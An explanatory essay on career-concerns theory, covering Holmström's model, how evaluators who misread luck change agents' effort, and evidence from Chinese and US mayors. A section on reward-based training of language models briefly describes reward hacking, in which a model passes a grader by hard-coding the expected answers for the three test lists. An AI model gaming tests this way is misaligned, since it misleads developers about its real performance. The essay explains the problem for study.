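# Does effort survive when an evaluator misreads noisy results?

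## Why would anyone work hard for an evaluator who sees only results?

People have a reason to work hard now if today's results change what others believe about their ability, and so affect their future pay, promotion or re-election. Economists call these incentives career concerns. They developed the idea to explain why salaried managers work hard without a bonus, and political scientists use similar ideas to explain how elected officials behave. In the theory, an agent, such as a manager or politician, does the work, and an evaluator, such as an employer or electorate, judges the agent from results that also reflect luck. The strength of the incentive depends on how the evaluator interprets those results, and evaluators can misinterpret them. Developers of AI models face a related problem because they train models on scores from graders that make mistakes.

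Take a mayor whose superiors judge him by his city's economic growth. This is roughly the position of Chinese city leaders, whose provincial superiors control their promotion and treat growth as a leading measure of performance, though researchers disagree about how closely promotion follows it in practice. Suppose the city grows by 8 percent in a year. Some of that comes from the mayor's ability, a lasting talent for the job that he will still have next year. Some comes from effort, such as evenings spent courting investors, which cost him something and which he could stop at any time. The rest is noise, meaning luck: a boom abroad, or a railway that somebody else planned. In the simplest version,

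result = ability + effort + noise,

and the superiors see only the left-hand side. Ability is the part they want to know, because it tells them what to expect of him in a bigger job.

Separating a leader's contribution from the other causes of a city's growth is hard even for researchers who have every city's figures. In *Subnational Leaders and Economic Growth*, Yao and Zhang (2014) studied 2,138 party secretaries and mayors in 312 Chinese cities between 1994 and 2010. They divided growth into parts due to the leader, the city, conditions common to all cities that year, and chance. The method depends on the 321 leaders who served in more than one city. Suppose, with invented numbers and leaving national conditions aside, that an official oversees growth of 10 percent in city A and later 7 percent in city B. If he contributed the same amount in both, A's conditions add 3 points more than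 B's. A colleague who managed 9 percent in A then looks 2 points worse than one who managed 8 percent in B. But if bad luck had lowered growth by 2 points during the first official's time in B, the two colleagues would be equals. The median stay in one city was three years, which gives luck little time to average out. The leader's part also still mixes ability with effort, as Yao and Zhang acknowledge.

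The American data are even less informative. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, matched the mayors of about 70 large US cities to local income and employment since 1970 and measured how much of the variation in growth lined up with who was in office. They then repeated the measurement after shuffling the order in which each city's mayors had served, keeping every term whole. The real mayors explained 60.8 percent of the variation in employment growth, and the shuffled mayors explained 60.6 percent on average. For income growth, the shuffled mayors explained slightly more than the real ones. Berry and Fowler acknowledge that there may be too little data to detect an effect. Mayors may also be too alike, since the test detects only differences between leaders. If all mayors were equally able and worked equally hard, it would find nothing even if their effort mattered a great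 deal. Berry and Fowler also fault a check in Yao and Zhang's work that shuffled single years instead of whole terms. Good years tend to come in runs, and a leader whose term coincides with a run looks talented. Shuffling single years breaks up the runs, which makes the check too easy to pass.

People still judge mayors on these outcomes. Arnold and Carnes, in *Holding Mayors Accountable*, used 150 surveys of New Yorkers from 1984 to 2009 and found that crime and the economy affected mayors' approval ratings. Hopkins and Pettingill studied big-city mayoral elections between 1990 and 2011 and found that crime and property values had no consistent effect on incumbents' vote shares, but that incumbents did better where unemployment was low relative to the national rate. That comparison is sensible because it keeps voters from blaming a mayor for a national slump, though they may still credit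 or blame the mayor for local luck.

### Hidden effort and two ways to reward it

A mayor on a fixed salary, with no later career to think about, gains nothing from giving up those evenings to meet investors, though the city benefits. His employer would pay for the effort but cannot observe it, and nobody can tell from the growth figure whether he made it. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

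One remedy is a contract that pays for results. If it promises the mayor $10,000 for each point of growth, an extra point is worth $10,000 to him regardless of what anyone thinks of his talent. This is an explicit incentive, and the contract specifies its strength. But the contract also pays for luck. If luck routinely moves growth by 2 points in either direction, it moves his pay by $20,000, and a cautious person will want a higher salary to accept that risk. A larger bonus increases both his effort and the risk.

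Most mayors have no such contract, but they do have a next job to think about. If their superiors use this year's growth to judge ability, and give the better posts to the people they think able, then a mayor has a reason to work, because effort raises growth and growth raises their estimate of his ability. Economists call this unwritten reason an implicit incentive. It requires some doubt about ability, because if the superiors already knew exactly how good he was, a strong year wouldn't change their estimate and he would gain nothing by producing one. Sensible superiors will expect effort and discount for it, but in Bengt Holmström's standard model of career concerns the agent works anyway, because slacking would make him look untalented.

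The incentive also depends on still having a chance of promotion, and the Chinese personnel system offers a rough way to see what happens without one. City leaders must retire at 60, and those past 57 rarely win promotion. Promotions cluster around the Communist Party's national congress, which meets every five years. In *Competence versus Incentive in Political Selection*, Xi, Yao and Zhang (2015) found that city growth rose by about half a percentage point with each year closer to the next congress. They found no such rise under leaders who would be 57 or older when it met. A later version of the study, *Capability and Opportunism* (Xi, Yao and Zhang, 2018), reports that a city official's chance of promotion also rises over the cycle, from about 9 percent in the first year to 25 percent in the fifth.

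An implicit incentive should produce this pattern, but some of it may be coincidence. The estimates of the cycle don't control for growth common to all cities in a year, because that control would overlap with the cycle, and China's national growth peaked in 2007, a congress year. A national boom should also have lifted growth in the older leaders' cities, so the lack of a detectable rise there supports the incentive explanation. But the older leaders are a minority of the sample, and a rise could go undetected in a small group.

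It also matters what the extra effort consists of. In the 2018 version, Xi and colleagues call the late surge opportunism. They describe leaders pushing credit, land development and debt-financed building to raise the figures before the congress, at some cost to later growth. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *Career Incentives, Land Allocation, and Local Government Debt*, found that a city leader's promotion stops depending on growth when a newly appointed provincial superior shares the leader's birthplace. Such leaders moved six to seven percentage points of planned land supply from industrial to residential use and slowed their borrowing, so a year later local debt was about 28 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, and output did not fall.

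If the contest had simply been making leaders work harder, output should have dropped once it ended. Lu and Zhang conclude that career incentives change what local growth is made of but not its level, although they cannot fully rule out that the new superior was also doing favours for his fellow townsman. In the theory, effort means any costly, hidden choice that improves the result, including choices the evaluator might disapprove of if it could see them.

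### Discipline and selection

Judging agents by results can make the current agent work, which political scientists call discipline, and can keep the better agents and remove the worse ones, which they call selection. A province might have either without the other. If all its mayors were equally talented, a credible threat to sack anyone whose city grew by less than 5 percent could discipline them, but there would be no better mayors to select. A province that carefully chose each mayor for one long term, with no promotion afterwards, would have selection without discipline.

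Encouraging good behaviour can also make it harder to identify whom to replace. Xi and colleagues trace this worry to the debates over the US Constitution and cite a 1999 analysis by the political scientist James Fearon. In his analysis, close monitoring gives bad politicians a strong reason to imitate good ones, so voters get better behaviour for now but lose the evidence they need to decide whom to replace.

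From their data, Xi and colleagues attribute more of the variation in growth to differences in competence than to incentives, so they suggest longer terms and more careful selection. They estimate that a mayor at the 75th percentile of competence adds 14 percentage points more to a city's annual growth than one at the 25th, which is very hard to believe. Some of that gap must be luck that their method credits to individuals, so an evaluator who promoted people on such estimates would partly reward luck.

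### Four ways to get the inference wrong

An evaluator can misjudge an agent because results are noisy, because it sees too little, because it has a wrong model of how results come about, or because it does not act on its own beliefs. These problems affect effort quite differently, though in everyday speech all of them are called bad judgement.

Noise is the mildest problem. Suppose the superiors understand exactly how growth arises but cannot see how much of it is luck. They will treat a good year as partly luck and raise their estimate of the mayor's ability by less than the extra growth. If an extra point of growth raises the estimate by 0.3 points, the updating weight is 0.3. The more growth varies with luck, the lower this weight and the smaller the mayor's reward for extra work. The superiors will still misjudge individual mayors, but their estimates won't be systematically too high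 or too low, and if ability stays fixed, the errors will shrink as years of results accumulate.

A worker has more reason to try hard when the firm knows less about the worker's ability, but less reason when it knows less about the luck behind the result. Liang (2022) covers both cases in exercises in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, a set of lecture notes. In one, the firm gets separate evidence of the worker's ability, so it relies less on the result and the worker has less reason to improve it. In the other, the firm gets separate evidence of luck, such as whether the worker had a rough day or some help. The firm can then subtract the luck and trust what remains, so the worker does more.

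An evaluator is misspecified when the true process behind the results is not among those it considers possible. *The Limits of Meritocracy*, a study of how Chinese mayors enforced the One Child Policy, offers a likely case. It finds that mayors' self-reported performance predicts promotion, while a measure they could not manipulate does not. The paper's explanation is that the government sincerely wants to promote able mayors but underestimates how poorly it can verify their reports. Another year of reports would not help such a government, because it would misread them in the same way. Selection suffers badly here, and although mayors still have a strong incentive, much of what it rewards is writing a good report.

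Some evaluators vote on something other than competence, even though their beliefs about it may be sound. *To Act or not to Act?* (2020) models an incumbent who must decide whether to act against a threat. In one version, the voters are "backward looking": they re-elect her if the decision looks right by election day, whatever it reveals about her competence. Better information about her competence would therefore not change her calculations, though better information about the threat might change them a lot. Such voters give up selection on ability, but they may still keep a good deal of discipline because they reward decisions that turn out well.

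### How a reward trains a model

A language model produces text a small piece at a time, drawing each piece from a set of probabilities determined by its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. Because of this, it will usually give different answers if asked the same question twice. Reward-based training, a form of reinforcement learning, uses that variety. The model produces some outputs for a prompt, a grader scores each one, and an update adjusts the parameters slightly to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers repeat the cycle over a large collection of prompts. The grader usually scores only the finished output, so two answers with the same score are encouraged or discouraged equally, even if one came from sound reasoning and the other from a lucky guess.

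Graders come in several forms. For a quality such as helpfulness, which no simple program can check, developers often use a reward model. They show people pairs of outputs for the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model to predict the choices. That model gives each output a score, and in the common design the chance that people prefer output A to output B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

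P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A and B have equal scores, people are equally likely to prefer either one, and if A scores 1 point higher, there is a 73 percent chance that they prefer A. The reward model can then score far more outputs than any group of people could read. When a task has a checkable answer, developers can instead use an automatic checker, which might run a program against a suite of tests or compare the final number in a math problem with the known solution. They also use general-purpose language models as graders, with written instructions on what to reward.

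A raw score says little by itself, because prompts differ in difficulty. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, handles this by scoring each output against others for the same prompt. The model writes a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is

advantage = (its score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation.

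Suppose the model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and the checker gives two of them a score of 1 and the other six a score of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Developers usually cap how far one update can move the model, and many add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

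Scores are normalised within the group, so if all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt's scores. A grader that adds the same bonus to every answer also changes nothing, because subtracting the mean removes the bonus, much as voters discount a national slump when they compare their city with the country. How far this resemblance between graders and evaluators goes is a harder question.

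For a model in training, the counterpart of effort is producing real solutions rather than outputs that merely score well. The model gives up no leisure to do this, and the training procedure doesn't require it to consider its future prospects. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it might write one that sorts any list, or one that checks for the three lists in the test suite and prints the expected answers. Both programs pass, so training makes both kinds of output more likely. The measure of effort is true performance, which is how well the model does according to a correct grader rather than the one used in training. For the sorting program, a correct grader might be a much larger set of tests that weren't used in training, or a careful programmer reading the code. Developers can usually check only a sample of outputs this way. If checking all of them were practical, they would use those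 checks for training.

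## How much effort does a correct but noisy inference produce?

In *Managerial Incentive Problems*, Holmström (1999) worked out how much effort an agent will make when the evaluator correctly interprets noisy results. Most later research on career concerns starts from his answer. He wrote the paper in 1982 to examine the economist Eugene Fama's claim that managers' concern for their reputation would often make them work properly without a bonus. Fama had no explicit model of hidden effort, so Holmström built one.

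### The two-period model

Holmström's model runs for many years, but two are enough to show its logic. In year 1 a manager works for a fixed salary, and his result is again the sum of ability, effort and noise. Ability and noise are independent and normally distributed, ability with mean m and noise with mean zero. The manager knows no more about his ability than employers do. Employers see the result but not its parts, and they compete to hire him for year 2. He won't make any effort in year 2, because no later job depends on it, so all he can offer an employer is his ability. Competition pushes his year-2 salary up to the employers' best estimate of that ability.

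To form the estimate, employers first have to guess his effort. Call the guess e*. They subtract it from the result, which leaves ability plus noise, and compare what is left with the average manager's ability. With bell curves, the best estimate follows a simple rule:

estimate of ability = m + w × (result − e* − m).

The number w is the updating weight:

w = var(ability) / (var(ability) + var(noise)).

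Here var stands for variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The weight is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences in ability. If the standard deviation of growth is 1 point from mayors' ability and 2 points from luck, the variances are 1 and 4, and the weight is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Superiors who saw a city grow 5 points faster than they expected would then raise their estimate of the mayor's ability by 1 point and attribute the other 4 to luck.

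Now consider the manager's choice. If he supplies effort e when employers expect e*, his result is higher by e − e*, and their estimate of him is higher by w × (e − e*). Each extra unit of effort therefore adds w to his expected salary in year 2. He keeps adding effort until one more unit would cost him as much as it brings in:

marginal cost of effort = discount factor × w.

The discount factor is the value to him today of a dollar next year.

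Liang solves the case in which the cost of effort is effort²/2 and the manager doesn't discount the future. The marginal cost of effort then equals effort itself, so the manager chooses effort equal to w. Effort is 0.5 if noise and ability have the same variance, 0.25 if the variance of noise is three times that of ability, and 0.01 if it is ninety-nine times as large. Effort approaches zero only as noise grows without limit.

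A unit of effort adds one unit to the result, and the efficient level of effort is 1, where the last bit of effort costs exactly what it produces. Output minus the cost of effort is 0.5 at that level and 0.375 at an effort of 0.5. Half the efficient effort therefore gives three-quarters of the possible benefit, because each additional bit of effort costs more than the one before. An effort of 0.25 gives about 44 percent.

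### Why work if nobody is fooled?

Employers can calculate how much effort the manager will choose as easily as he can. With equal variances, they expect an effort of 0.5 and subtract 0.5 from his result. Their estimate of his ability is then, on average, the same as if nobody had worked, so his effort seems to gain him nothing.

Suppose the manager stops working. His result falls by 0.5, and employers, who still expect him to work, put the shortfall down partly to bad luck and partly to low ability. Their estimate of his ability drops by 0.25, and so does his salary, while avoiding the effort is worth only 0.125 to him. He also loses by working harder than they expect. Raising his effort from 0.5 to 1 would add 0.25 to his salary, but he would need 0.375 to make up for the extra work. Holmström compares the manager's position to a rat race, since working the expected amount doesn't improve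 his reputation but working less would damage it.

The employers and the manager could not settle on no effort at all. If employers expected none, an extra unit of effort would still raise their estimate of his talent by w, so he would work anyway and they would mistake his effort for talent. Employers who understood his position would therefore expect some effort, and the only expectation that proves right is 0.5. The manager is still paid for this effort. In Holmström's version, employers pay in advance for the output they expect, so his year-1 salary already includes the effort's value.

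The formula also shows why the incentive needs some doubt about ability. If everyone already knows an agent's ability, its variance is zero, and so is w. Noise in the results also weakens the incentive, but only the ratio of the variance of ability to the variance of the noise matters. An agent judged on very erratic results may therefore work as hard as one judged on steady results if the evaluator is correspondingly less sure of his ability.

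### What the incentive depends on in general

Bell curves and simple addition make the arithmetic easy, but career concerns don't require them. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, derived a condition that holds for almost any relation between ability, effort and results:

marginal cost of effort = covariance of ability with the likelihood ratio.

This leaves out the discount factor, which is included in the cost. The likelihood ratio is the proportional change in a result's probability when the agent works slightly harder. If a little more effort raises the probability of 10 percent growth by 3 percent and lowers the probability of 2 percent growth by 4 percent, the ratio is positive for 10 percent growth and negative for 2 percent growth. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The agent therefore has a strong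 incentive when the results that hard work makes more likely are also the results that able agents tend to get.

Growth figures give a mayor a career incentive to work because they reflect both his ability and his effort. An aptitude test might measure his ability very well, but if effort in office can't change his score, the test gives him no reason to work. A record of his hours would show how hard he worked, but if able and less able mayors keep the same hours, it gives him no career incentive either, because it wouldn't change his superiors' opinion of his ability.

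In the bell-curve model, the likelihood ratio of a result is its distance above the expected result, divided by the total variance of results. The covariance of this ratio with ability is again w.

Yildirim (2026), in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, states the condition in terms of pay. Incentives are strong when the wage is high in the cases where the data are the clearest evidence of high effort. He applies this to colleagues with similar talents. When a colleague does well, employers think better of the whole cohort, and the agent's wage rises. But they also have more reason to attribute the agent's own result to talent, which makes it weaker evidence of effort. His wage is therefore sometimes high when the evidence of his effort is weak. This lowers the covariance between his wage and that evidence, and tempts him to rely on his colleagues' reputations.

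Dewatripont and colleagues also found that if ability follows a bell curve and adds to effort, the marginal incentive equals the variance of the evaluator's estimates divided by the variance of true ability, whatever the distribution of the noise. An evaluator who correctly reads noisy results will give almost everyone a similar rating, and an agent has little to gain by improving his. The formula is useful for something like city growth, where luck includes the occasional financial crisis and probably doesn't follow a bell curve. It applies only to an evaluator with correct beliefs, since one who underrates luck could produce widely spread estimates by mistaking luck for ability.

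In the bell-curve model, a more accurate measure of results always produces more effort. This doesn't hold in general, since Dewatripont and colleagues construct cases in which a coarser report of the results produces more effort.

### When ability and effort reinforce each other

In the additive model, employers learn as much about ability from a lazy manager's result as from a hard-working one's, so the incentive to work doesn't depend on how much effort they expect. Gan and Li (2025), in *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns*, study the case where it does. In their example, ability affects a project's chance of success only if the worker makes an effort, and effort raises that chance more for abler workers.

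In an invented example, half of all workers are able. Workers who shirk succeed 40 percent of the time, whatever their ability. When they try, able workers succeed 80 percent of the time and less able ones 50 percent. If employers expect effort, they put the chance that a worker is able at 62 percent after a success and 29 percent after a failure. Trying raises a worker's average chance of success from 40 to 65 percent, which raises his expected reputation by about 8 percentage points. If employers expect him to shirk, they learn nothing about his ability from either outcome, so trying doesn't improve his reputation.

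So if the worker values 8 points of reputation more than avoiding the effort, there are two stable outcomes: either employers expect effort and he works, or they expect shirking and he shirks. Their inference is correct in both, and the amount of noise outside the worker's control is the same. Dewatripont and colleagues had already noticed that this could happen when effort and ability multiply each other. Gan and Li add bonuses for success and find that the cheapest way to rule out shirking is to give workers with identical qualifications different bonuses and keep the individual amounts private. Other employers know that some of these workers have a strong reason to try, so they treat failure as stronger evidence of low ability, which gives even workers with small bonuses more reason to try.

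Managers can also work too hard when effort and ability do not simply add together. If they move into jobs that suit their perceived ability, a better reputation brings a better match as well as a higher rating, so they can gain more from looking able than their extra work is worth. Holmström compares this to students who work hard for grades when the studying itself produces nothing of value.

### Does effort last?

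In a longer career, a result affects more than one salary, and employers know more about the manager each year. Suppose that his ability is fixed, that employers are initially as uncertain about it as they are about luck in a single year, and that he values next year's money at 90 percent of this year's. An extra unit of effort in year 1 raises his salary by 1/2 in year 2, when employers have seen one result, by 1/3 in year 3, when they have seen two, then by 1/4, and so on. After discounting, these gains add up to about 1.56. With the same cost of effort as before, his first-year effort is therefore about 1.56, above the efficient level of 1.

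By year 10, the first gain from an extra unit of effort is only 1/11, since employers have many other results to go on. Effort falls to 0.80 in year 5, 0.53 in year 10 and 0.32 in year 20, and continues towards zero. Good or bad luck doesn't change this path, because employers' uncertainty in the bell-curve model shrinks at the same rate whatever results they see, as Wolitzky (2024) explains in a lecture, *Reputation in Markets*. Holmström thought this pattern, with the young overworking and the old making little effort, fitted casual observation. He cites a study by James Medoff and Katharine Abraham suggesting that younger workers were more productive in similar jobs, though he did not find its evidence overwhelming.

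These figures assume a career with no fixed end. The incentive weakens further as retirement approaches, because even an evaluator who is still learning has fewer years left to reward the agent. Gibbons and Murphy (1991) argued in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns* that firms should therefore tie pay most closely to results just before retirement, and they found support for this in the relation between chief executives' pay and their companies' share prices. The Chinese mayors who were too old for promotion had lost a similar incentive, but had no contract to make up for it.

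Ability may also change, as when an industry adopts new technology or a manager's skills go out of date, and old results then become a poor guide to current ability. Holmström models this by adding a random shock to ability every year. Suppose the shocks have half the variance of the noise, and employers start the year as uncertain about ability as they are about the noise. The year's result halves their uncertainty about ability, and the next shock restores it, so the updating weight stays at 0.5. An extra unit of effort raises salary by 0.5 next year, 0.25 the year after, 0.125 after that, and so on, because newer results gradually displace older ones. At the same discount factor of 0.9, the manager exerts an effort of about 0.82 in every year of their career.

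Without discounting, those gains would add up to 1, the efficient level. Fama was right in this case, which is part of Holmström's Proposition 1. Under the proposition, steady effort never exceeds the efficient level. It comes closer to that level when the manager is more patient, when ability varies more, and when there is less noise.

Noise reduces effort much less here than in the two-period model. If the variance of noise becomes fifty times as large while the shocks to ability stay the same, steady effort falls from 0.82 to about 0.46. In the two-period model, noise with fifty times the variance of ability would leave an effort of 0.02. Employers react less to each result when results are noisier, but they use each one for longer. They also remain more uncertain about ability, so each result influences them more than it otherwise would. For a patient agent with a long career, noise mostly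 delays the reward. It reduces effort sharply when he is impatient or will leave before the reward arrives.

Effort takes time to settle at the steady level. If employers know unusually little about a newcomer, he starts above that level and his effort falls toward it. If he arrives with a long record, he starts below it and works harder as his old results become less relevant.

*Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects errors in Holmström's published equations. One formula counts a reward in the same year as the effort, although the manager receives that year's salary before he does the work. Another includes an extra factor, which would give a steady effort of 0.41 instead of 0.82 in the example above. The formula behind Proposition 1 is correct, but it doesn't follow from the equation printed just before it. Heinsalu also shows that effort fades to zero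 only if the manager dislikes even the first bit of effort. A manager who would happily work ten hours a week for nothing will keep working those hours. And with fixed ability and no discounting, the gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to infinity, so the model gives no sensible level of effort. Holmström's main results still hold after these corrections.

However, the steady decline under fixed ability depends on effort and ability adding together to produce output. *Career concerns with exponential learning* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2017) models an agent seeking a single breakthrough. Only a skilled agent can achieve it, and more effort tends to bring it sooner. Effort rises at first and falls later in the career, and the agent works "too little, too late".

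### Voters who can only keep or replace

In Holmström's model, a manager's good reputation keeps its value even after he stops trying, because an able manager produces more than a less able one with or without effort. Wolitzky contrasts this with a model by George Mailath and Larry Samuelson, in which a competent firm differs from an inept one only in that it can make an effort. Once customers expect the competent firm to stop trying, its reputation is worth nothing to them. If firms never change type, the prospect of this can remove the competent firm's incentive to try even at the start.

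Politicians may face a similar problem, because voters often want to know whether an incumbent will work for them at all. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) ask whether the power to replace incumbents is enough to make effort last. In their model, politicians can stay in office indefinitely, while each voter cares only about the present period. The voter looks at the incumbent's record and either keeps him or replaces him with a newcomer. Whoever holds office then secretly works or shirks, and voters see a noisy signal of his choice. Some politicians always work. The others are opportunists, who enjoy office and dislike effort, and voters can tell the two types apart only by their records.

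Kartik and colleagues first show that voters can get opportunists to work in every period only if politicians are patient, effort is not too burdensome and the signs of it are reasonably accurate. Suppose the burden of effort equals a fifth of the value of a period in office, and voters see a simple pass or fail that matches the incumbent's behaviour 80 percent of the time. Opportunists can then have enough reason to work if they value the next period at least 31 percent as much as the present one. At 60 percent accuracy they must value it at least 71 percent as much, and at 55 percent no amount of patience is enough. Noise lowers effort gradually in Holmström's model, but in Kartik and colleagues' model constant effort becomes impossible once the signs are too noisy.

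Constant effort isn't guaranteed in the long run, even on the side of that point where it is possible. Voters can also settle into sometimes removing an incumbent despite a good record, because they expect an opportunist with that record to shirk more than a new one would. Their expectation is correct, so the pattern sustains itself, and every incumbent eventually loses office while shirking keeps recurring.

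Where constant effort is impossible, every equilibrium still leads eventually to permanent effort. An opportunist eventually loses office, because he has no reason to keep working without the threat of replacement, and voters replace him once his record makes them nearly sure that he is an opportunist who will shirk. A good politician can also lose office through bad luck, but each one has some chance of building a reputation so strong that voters never remove him, so given enough newcomers, one of them will.

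Under these conditions, lasting effort comes from voters selecting a good politician, who would have worked anyway. Kartik and colleagues prove that such a politician eventually arrives, but they put no limit on how long that takes. When good politicians are rare and replacing an incumbent is easy, newly installed opportunists almost certainly shirk. If there are no good politicians, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone shirks. It is also unclear whether the result would hold for a single voter who planned ahead.

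Retirement matters here too, though for a different reason than in Gibbons and Murphy's work. If incumbents sometimes die or retire, even the best politician eventually leaves and voters must search again, so selection alone can't make effort permanent. If such departures are rare enough, and opportunists' incentives are otherwise unchanged, a good politician is in office almost all of the time.

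## What happens when the evaluator underrates luck?

The employers in Holmström's model know exactly how much of the variation in results comes from luck. Real evaluators have to guess, and psychologists have found that people tend to attribute too much of what someone does to the person and too little to the circumstances. Lee Ross named this tendency the fundamental attribution error in 1977. An evaluator who makes this mistake reacts too strongly to results, which should make good results more valuable to the agent. Whether the agent then works harder depends on how the evaluator's opinion affects the reward.

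### The fundamental attribution error

The classic experiment is about opinions rather than performance. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) gave 51 Duke University students a short essay on Fidel Castro's Cuba, presented as another student's exam answer. The exam question printed with it showed whether the writer had chosen which side to argue or the instructor had assigned it. The students estimated the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). When the side was chosen, they rated writers of pro-Castro essays at 59.6 and writers of anti-Castro essays at 17.4. An assigned side should have told them very little about the writer, but their estimates were still half as far apart, at 44.1 and 22.9.

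Jones and Harris wondered whether some students had missed the instructions, so they repeated the experiment with debate speeches. Readers of the assigned pro-Castro speech rated the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom, so they had understood. The average estimates were still 41.3 and 23.7. The inference may be partly right, since a debater who must defend Castro still picks the arguments, and a fluent defence could hint at some sympathy. Jones and Harris concluded that people do allow for circumstances, though probably less than they should.

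The finding has held up better than many from that period. *The Social Explanatory Styles Questionnaire*, a 2014 paper, describes a version about affirmative action in which the side an essay took shifted readers' estimates by 2 standard deviations when the writer had a choice and by 0.84 when the writer had none. Many Labs 2, a project that repeated psychology experiments with participants from six continents, reliably reproduced the effect, according to Medical Xpress (2018). Researchers agree less about the cause. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, reviewed nearly thirty years of research and argued that several different mistakes produce the same pattern.

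In one of their illustrations, which is closer to the mayor's situation, people may rate basketball players shooting free throws in a badly lit gym as less able than players in a well-lit one, even when chance decided who played where. Similarly, most participants in an experiment in *Inflated Applicants* bet mainly on leniently graded contestants, despite knowing that the grading standards were arbitrary.

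Glaeser and Ponzetto (2017), in *Fundamental Errors in the Voting Booth*, turned this tendency into a mistake about variances. Their voters know how much results vary in total, but they put too little of the variation down to luck and the rest down to ability:

perceived share of luck = (1 − bias) × true share of luck.

The bias runs from 0, for voters who judge luck's role correctly, to 1, for voters who think luck plays no part. Voters' updating weight is the share of the variation they attribute to ability. If luck accounts for 75 percent of the variation, the correct weight is 0.25. Voters with a bias of one third think luck accounts for 50 percent, so they use 0.5.

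Glaeser and Ponzetto assume that these voters are completely certain of their beliefs about luck, so the voters never discover their mistake. This is a strong assumption, because the public in the model eventually learns how able each past incumbent was. A voter who kept track would see that politicians differ less in ability than he thought.

### When pay follows the estimate

The effect on effort is easiest to see in the two-period model, where a manager's next salary equals the employers' estimate of his ability. Under the same assumptions as before, if the true variance is 1 for ability and 3 for luck, employers who know these variances use a weight of 0.25 and the manager chooses an effort of 0.25.

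Suppose employers believe both variances are 2. A result 4 points better than they expected then raises their estimate by 2 points instead of 1. An extra unit of effort therefore adds 0.5 to the manager's salary, and he chooses an effort of 0.5. Output minus the cost of effort, the measure used earlier, rises from 44 percent of its maximum to 75 percent.

The true variances don't affect his decision, because employers pay him according to what they believe. Glaeser and Ponzetto point out that the agent doesn't need to share the evaluator's mistake or know how much luck really matters. He only needs to predict how the evaluator will react to his results. A manager who thinks business is nearly all luck will work just as hard as one who thinks it is nearly all talent, so long as both know what their employers think.

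Employers who underrate luck still predict a manager's effort correctly, so their estimates of ability are right on average, but they misjudge individuals. When good luck adds two points to a manager's results, they credit him with a full point of ability he doesn't have, while employers who judge luck correctly would credit him with half a point. The average squared error of their estimates is 1, compared with 0.75 for employers who judge luck correctly. That makes their estimates no more accurate than ignoring results and rating every manager as average, which also gives an error of 1. Even so, managers put in twice as much effort as they would for employers who judge luck correctly.

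The opposite mistake has no such advantage. If employers think the variances are 0.5 and 3.5, they overrate luck, and their weight falls to 0.125. Effort also falls to 0.125, and the average squared error rises to 0.81. These employers get less work than employers with correct beliefs and judge people less accurately.

In a longer career, underrating luck can produce too much effort. In the earlier example with fixed ability, employers who thought the variances were equal got an effort of 1.56 in the first year. If the true variances are 1 and 3, employers who know them get about 1.04, which is almost exactly efficient, so the extra effort burdens the manager more than the added output is worth. The difference shrinks as the manager's record grows. By year 10, effort is 0.47 with correct employers and 0.53 with mistaken ones.

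### When the evaluator can only keep or dismiss

An incumbent politician gets no bonus for seeming brilliant. He needs voters to think him at least as good as the average challenger, and anything beyond that is wasted. With a single task, voters keep him if

w × (result − expected result) ≥ 0,

where w is the updating weight they use. Any positive w gives the same answer, because the left-hand side is positive whenever the result beats expectations. Voters who use a weight of 0.5 think more highly of a successful incumbent than voters who use 0.25, but they cast the same votes.

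Effort still matters because it makes the incumbent more likely to beat expectations. The size of this effect depends on the total variance of results, which these voters have right. The true variances in this table are always 1 and 3, for a total of 4, so a small increase in effort raises the chance of re-election by about 0.20 per unit. If keeping office is worth 1 to the politician and effort costs him what it costs the manager, he chooses an effort of 0.20 whatever voters believe about luck.

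| Variances the evaluator believes in (ability, luck) | Updating weight | Effort when pay follows the estimate | Effort when the evaluator keeps or dismisses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 3.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| 1 and 3 (correct) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 4 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), compared the same two kinds of reward for evaluators with correct beliefs. Their bureaucrat wants to look as talented as possible, while their politician wants to clear the bar for re-election. They found that a real increase in the spread of ability makes the bureaucrat work harder and the politician work less. If the variance of ability in the example rose from 1 to 5, the bureaucrat's effort would rise from 0.25 to about 0.63, because results would reveal more about talent. The politician's would fall from 0.20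 to 0.14, because larger swings in results would make his effort less likely to decide the election. If the evaluator only mistakenly believed that ability varied more, the bureaucrat would still work harder, but the politician wouldn't work less, because actual results would vary no more than before.

Glaeser and Ponzetto's politician divides a fixed budget between public services and his own pocket, so his counterpart of effort is leaving the money alone. According to their Proposition 1, when voters care equally about each service,

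share he keeps = 1 / (1 + k × sum of (w × ρ) / √(sum of (w × σ)²)).

Here w is the weight voters use for a service, ρ measures how strongly the service responds to spending, σ is the standard deviation of its results, and k is larger for a more patient politician. With only one service, w appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Voters who underrate luck read too much into the politician's spending, which tempts him to spend more. They also read too much into events he can't control, which makes spending less likely to decide the election. These two effects offset each other exactly. The weight also cancels with several services if luck accounts for the same share of the variation in all of them.

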